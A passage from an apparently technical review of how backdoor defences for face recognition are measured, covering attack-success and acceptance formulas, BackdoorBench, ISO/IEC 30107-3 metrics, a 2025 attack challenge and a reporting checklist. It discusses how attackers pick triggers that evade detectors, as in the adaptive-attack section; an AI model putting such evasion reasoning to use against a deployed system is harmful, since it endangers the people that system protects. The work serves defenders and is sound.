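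If the system turns away everyone it flags, an attacker has to escape the detector and then activate the backdoor:

attack success = (1 − d) × A_miss

genuine acceptance = (1 − f) × C_pass

If the system corrects flagged images and tries again, some of the flagged visitors get in too. Let A_corr be the share of corrected triggered images that the recogniser still names as the target, and C_corr the share of corrected clean images that it names correctly. Then

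attack success = (1 − d) × A_miss + d × A_corr

genuine acceptance = (1 − f) × C_pass + f × C_corr.

As an invented example, take d = 0.95, f = 0.03, A_miss = 0.90, A_corr = 0.05, C_pass = 0.98 and C_corr = 0.80.

| What happens to flagged images | Attack success | Genuine acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% | 0.97 × 0.98 = 95.1% |
| Correction | 0.045 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.3% | 0.9506 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 97.5% |

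Correction doubles the attack success rate, even though it fails on only 5% of the triggered images it receives. The detector sends nearly all triggered images to the correction step, so failures there add about as many successful attacks as the detector's own misses.

### Why each rate depends on the detector's decision

A study that tests the detector and the recogniser separately measures the overall ASR, which can differ greatly from A_miss. Suppose 950 of 1,000 triggered images show the trigger clearly and all activate the backdoor. In the other 50, hair half hides the trigger, and only ten activate it. The overall ASR is 96%. If the detector flags exactly the 950 clear images, A_miss is 20% and only 1% of attacks get through. Multiplying the detector's miss rate by the overall ASR would give 0.05 × 0.96, or 4.8%.

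If the overall ASR is A and the detection rate is d, the share of attacks that escape detection and succeed lies between A − d (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of A and 1 − d. With an ASR of 96% and a detection rate of 95%, the share is between 1% and 5%. Researchers can find the exact share by running the recogniser on the images that the detector missed. Le Roux and colleagues did the equivalent when they measured each stage of their systems only on the faces that had reached it.

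C_corr needs the same care, because flagged clean faces are not a random sample. They may include more people with heavy make-up or unusual glasses, who are harder for the recogniser to identify even before any correction. Wahida and colleagues checked their correction on randomly selected clean images rather than the relevant ones, the eight clean images that their detector had flagged.

The formulas also apply to defences without a separate detector. The masked autoencoder, for example, processes every image, so d and f are both 1. Putting the invented detector in front of it in the VGGFace2 test would raise clean accuracy from 92.9% to about 95.4%, because only 3% of clean faces would go through the repair. But the ASR would rise from 2.2% to about 7.1%, because attacks the detector missed would reach the recogniser unrepaired. These estimates assume that the detector's decisions are independent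 of how well the repair works, which only a joint test could confirm.

No such formula works for a filter on training data, because its effect shows only in the next recogniser.

### When to reject and when to correct

The choice between correction and rejection depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the door has 10,000 visits a day and one visit in 10,000 is an attack. In the invented example, correction lets in about 240 more genuine visitors a day than rejection does, and one more attacker about every 21 days. Correction is therefore better if admitting one attacker does less harm than turning away about 5,000 genuine visitors.

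More generally, let π be the share of visits that are attacks, and let K be the harm of admitting one attacker divided by the harm of refusing one genuine visitor. Correction is better when

K < (1 − π) × f × C_corr / (π × d × A_corr).

If one visit in 1,000 is an attack, the limit in the example falls from about 5,000 to about 500. Rejecting flagged visitors is probably better for a server room with a guard nearby, since the guard can check a badge in a minute and an intruder could do great damage. Correction might be better for an unstaffed gym, where a refused member has to go home.

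Rejection protects better than correction against repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 21% chance of getting in under rejection and 38% under correction. If the first alarm also brings a guard, the attacker's chance under rejection stays at about 4.5%, however many attempts they planned. A system that corrects images without raising an alarm loses this advantage.

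These two rates leave out one benefit of correction. Some people may set off the backdoor by accident, as the volunteers in headbands did in the tests by Wenger and colleagues. Rejection turns them away, while a good correction identifies them correctly. Measuring this benefit requires recovery accuracy, with a separate count of wrong names other than the target's.

### What BackdoorBench reports

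BackdoorBench is the closest thing to a standard benchmark for backdoor defences in general. Wu and colleagues used it to test 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning levels. They provide the models and poisoned data for download, so researchers can test new defences against the same attacks as earlier ones. The benchmark reports clean accuracy, ASR and recovery accuracy separately, along with the defence effectiveness rate described earlier.

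The benchmark by Wu and colleagues contains no face recognition data. Two of its datasets show everyday objects and animals, one shows traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 general classes. The images are at most 64 pixels wide, while the extractors tested by Le Roux and colleagues take face images 112 pixels wide. Most defences had a much lower effectiveness rate on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets, and Wu and colleagues conclude that future tests should use larger datasets. Good results on ten classes of small images are therefore weak evidence that a defence would work on a face recogniser trained to identify a thousand people. The blended attack that Chen and colleagues had tried on faces was among the hardest to remove on all four datasets.

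Recovery accuracy in the benchmark needs a reference point. Defences left a larger share of triggered images with a wrong label other than the target as the number of classes grew. Some of this is ordinary error, since one of the networks, trained normally on clean data, gets only 57.8% of Tiny ImageNet right. Even a perfect repair would therefore leave about 42% of the images with wrong labels. But ordinary error cannot explain the whole pattern, because this share was larger on traffic signs than on the ten-class object pictures, even though the same network is more accurate on the signs (98.1% compared with 93.7%).

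Wu and colleagues also warn that attack performance often varies widely between repeats, because the usual method chooses at random which images to poison. A small difference between two defences in one run is therefore weak evidence that one is better. They also left out methods that were hard to reproduce or had too many settings, which makes the benchmark more reliable but probably makes the published defences as a group look easier to use than they are.

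### What the antispoofing standard reports

ISO/IEC 30107-3 separates the detector's errors from those of the whole system, much as the formulas above do. In that standard, a presentation attack is an attempt to interfere with the system at the camera.

| Measure in the standard | Meaning | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of attacks of one type that the detector classes as genuine | 1 − d |
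| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the detector classes as attacks | f |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of impostor attacks of one type that the full system accepts | Attack success |
| Relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR) | IAPAR plus the false rejection rate, at a fixed threshold | Attack success plus genuine visitors refused |

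The most useful rule for backdoor research is that testers must rate each type of attack separately. ISO illustrates the reason with two systems tested on ten types of artefact. The first detects every artefact of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of each type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth type can get past it every time. The standard therefore has a version of APCER that uses only the most successful type of attack within a given level of attacker skill and resources.

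Results should also be reported separately for each kind of trigger. In tests by Wenger and colleagues, STRIP detected 31% of worn triggers on average but only 11% of the outlined tattoos. Separate rates require more test images. If showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300 triggered images without a miss, showing it for ten kinds of trigger takes 3,000.

The standard covers only part of a backdoor attack. Wearing a trigger in front of the camera fits its definition of a presentation attack, but poisoning the training data and assessing the system's overall security are outside its scope. Researchers can borrow its measures, but passing a test based on them does not show that a recogniser has no backdoor.

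### The strengths and limits of a single score

RIAPAR is new in the 2023 edition. In Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*, the vendor ID R&D argues that it is hard to judge from the two detector error rates how a product will work in practice, whereas RIAPAR covers both security and convenience.

A combined score makes it harder to report only the better of two numbers. A detector that flags everyone has a perfect APCER of 0%, but its RIAPAR under rejection is 100%. But a combined score depends on an assumption about how much each kind of error matters. RIAPAR adds the two error rates with equal weight, which gives 9.4% for rejection and 11.8% for correction in the invented example, so rejection ranks better.

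BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate favours rejection too. If the undefended system has an ASR of 90% and accepts 98% of genuine visitors, the rate is 0.913 for rejection and 0.901 for correction. The agreement is no coincidence. Write A₀ and C₀ for the attack success and genuine acceptance of the undefended system. As long as the defence raises neither of them,

defence effectiveness rate = (2 + A₀ − C₀ − RIAPAR) / 2.

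The two scores therefore always rank defences of the same system in the same order. Both give one point of attack success the same weight as one point of genuine acceptance. This would suit a door where half the visitors are attackers and admitting an attacker is as harmful as refusing a colleague. If one visit in 10,000 is an attack and admitting an attacker is 1,000 times as harmful as refusing a colleague, correction is the better choice, although both scores favour rejection.

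The maximum defence effectiveness rate also depends on the attack. A perfect defence scores (1 + A₀)/2, so the maximum is 0.70 against an attack that works 40% of the time. This makes it harder to interpret the results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which tests a detector on BackdoorBench models. When the detector could compare all the test images with each other, its average rate was 0.97 with 5% of the training data poisoned and 0.70 with 0.1% poisoned. The detector may have done worse, the attacks may have been weaker, or both, and the score alone cannot show which. The study also used the detection threshold that gave the highest score. A defender who does not know which images carry a trigger could not do this, so the figures are best cases.

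Averages and misprints are further reasons to publish the separate scores behind a combined one. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports an average of 98.06% on Tiny ImageNet for what it calls the defense efficacy rate. Its printed formula swaps the changes in accuracy and ASR, so it would give a good defence a low score. The reported average presumably comes from the usual formula, which readers can check because the paper also lists accuracy and ASR.

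### When the attacker knows the defence

All these rates are specific to one trigger, and an attacker who knows about the detector can choose a different one. In the invented example, the detector caught 95% of the triggered images and the backdoor worked on 90% of the rest, so 4.5% of attacks succeeded. Suppose a second trigger activates the backdoor only 50% of the time, but the detector catches only 40% of the images containing it. Then 30% of attacks succeed (0.60 × 0.50), even though the second trigger would look weaker than the first in a test of the undefended recogniser.

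An adaptive test measures the defence against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to get around it. The difference between the ordinary and adaptive results shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the defence. A good starting point for designing an adaptive test is the assumption behind the defence. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, STRIP on the trigger still working when blended with other pictures, and spectral signatures on poisoned images being a minority. According to Wu and colleagues, new attacks and defences both rest on such assumptions, which more advanced methods quickly break.

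Some of the seven evaluations included attacks of this sort. When Doan and colleagues tested Februus against a trigger meant to work for only 50 people, the ASR after repair was 15.24%, compared with 0.00% for the ordinary trigger. The higher figure is more useful for judging the limits of Februus.

A defence that passes an adaptive test may still fail against a more skilful attacker. ISO points out that testers with different experience and resources can get different error rates with the same type of artefact. A paper should therefore state what its attacker knew, whether the attacker could query the defended system, and how much time or computing power the attacker had. It should also give the result for the most successful attack tested, because an attacker would use that one.

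### What a shared challenge can add

In a shared challenge, outsiders choose the attacks, so developers cannot tune a defence to the test. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes one held at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). It concerned images altered to fool ordinary recognisers and involved no backdoors, but most of its design would suit a challenge on backdoor defences.

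The organisers gave every team the same training data from CelebA and LFW, with examples of ten attack methods. The hidden test had 11,000 clean same-person pairs, 100,000 different-person pairs and 264,000 attacks. Three of its four attack methods were new to the teams. In one track, teams had to detect altered images. The organisers ranked the teams on APCER, BPCER, F1 and AUC, and added up each team's four ranks.

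| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged | AUC | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 | 7 |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 | 16 |

BioLab's second entry and Team-Roma tied, although the first would reject about 1,700 of 10,000 genuine visitors and the second 43. The ranking also depends on which entries take part. Without the winning entry, the next three would each have had a total of 9.

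Separate results for each attack were more informative than the overall AUC. Team-Roma's AUC was 0.989 overall but 0.773 on images with a grid of black lines over the face, one of the attacks the teams had not seen.

The second track tested recognisers under attack and scored them by (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR), where EER is the equal error rate. The winner scored 0.51 and the last team 0.24, while random guessing would score 0.25. On the grid attack, the last team had the highest score, 0.26, even though its equal error rate on clean faces was 39%, compared with 4% for the winner. Because its recogniser already made so many errors, the attack had less accuracy to reduce.

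A backdoor version would need to give teams poisoned training data or finished recognisers, and keep the triggers and some clean models secret. The TrojAI programme did much of this for models in general. Keeping these secret does not replace an adaptive test. Tremoço and colleagues used a public recogniser as a stand-in to prepare attacks, so nobody designed an attack against a particular team's defence.

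### A reporting checklist

- Count models, people, images and kinds of trigger separately. The Neural Cleanse experiments on faces used thousands of images but only three clean models.
- Publish the counts behind every detection score, with "poisoned" as the positive class. The TrueBiometric paper counted clean images as the positives when it calculated precision, which made the result look better.
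- Give the false alarm rate next to the detection rate, and test ordinary glasses, hats and make-up separately. In the tests with worn triggers, activation clustering flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones.
- Report clean accuracy, ASR and recovery accuracy before and after the defence, on the recogniser that will use it. Februus's small loss of clean accuracy did not carry over to another network.
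- Run the same source images through a clean recogniser, with and without the trigger. In the BA-BAM study, even a clean model often mistook Powell for Bush.
- Include a control that could show the defence to be unnecessary or the success to be empty. BA-BAM needed a comparison with deleting the flagged images, and TrueBiometric needed a correction towards the wrong name.
- Measure what happens to the images that the detector actually missed and flagged. TrueBiometric's check on random clean images does not show how the correction treats false alarms.
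- List results for each trigger and highlight the worst, including at least one attack designed with the defence in mind. An average would have hidden how badly STRIP did on outlined tattoos.
- Fix the matching threshold on clean faces, then test the complete system with photographs from different days. The sticky-note attack worked far less often across days than within one.
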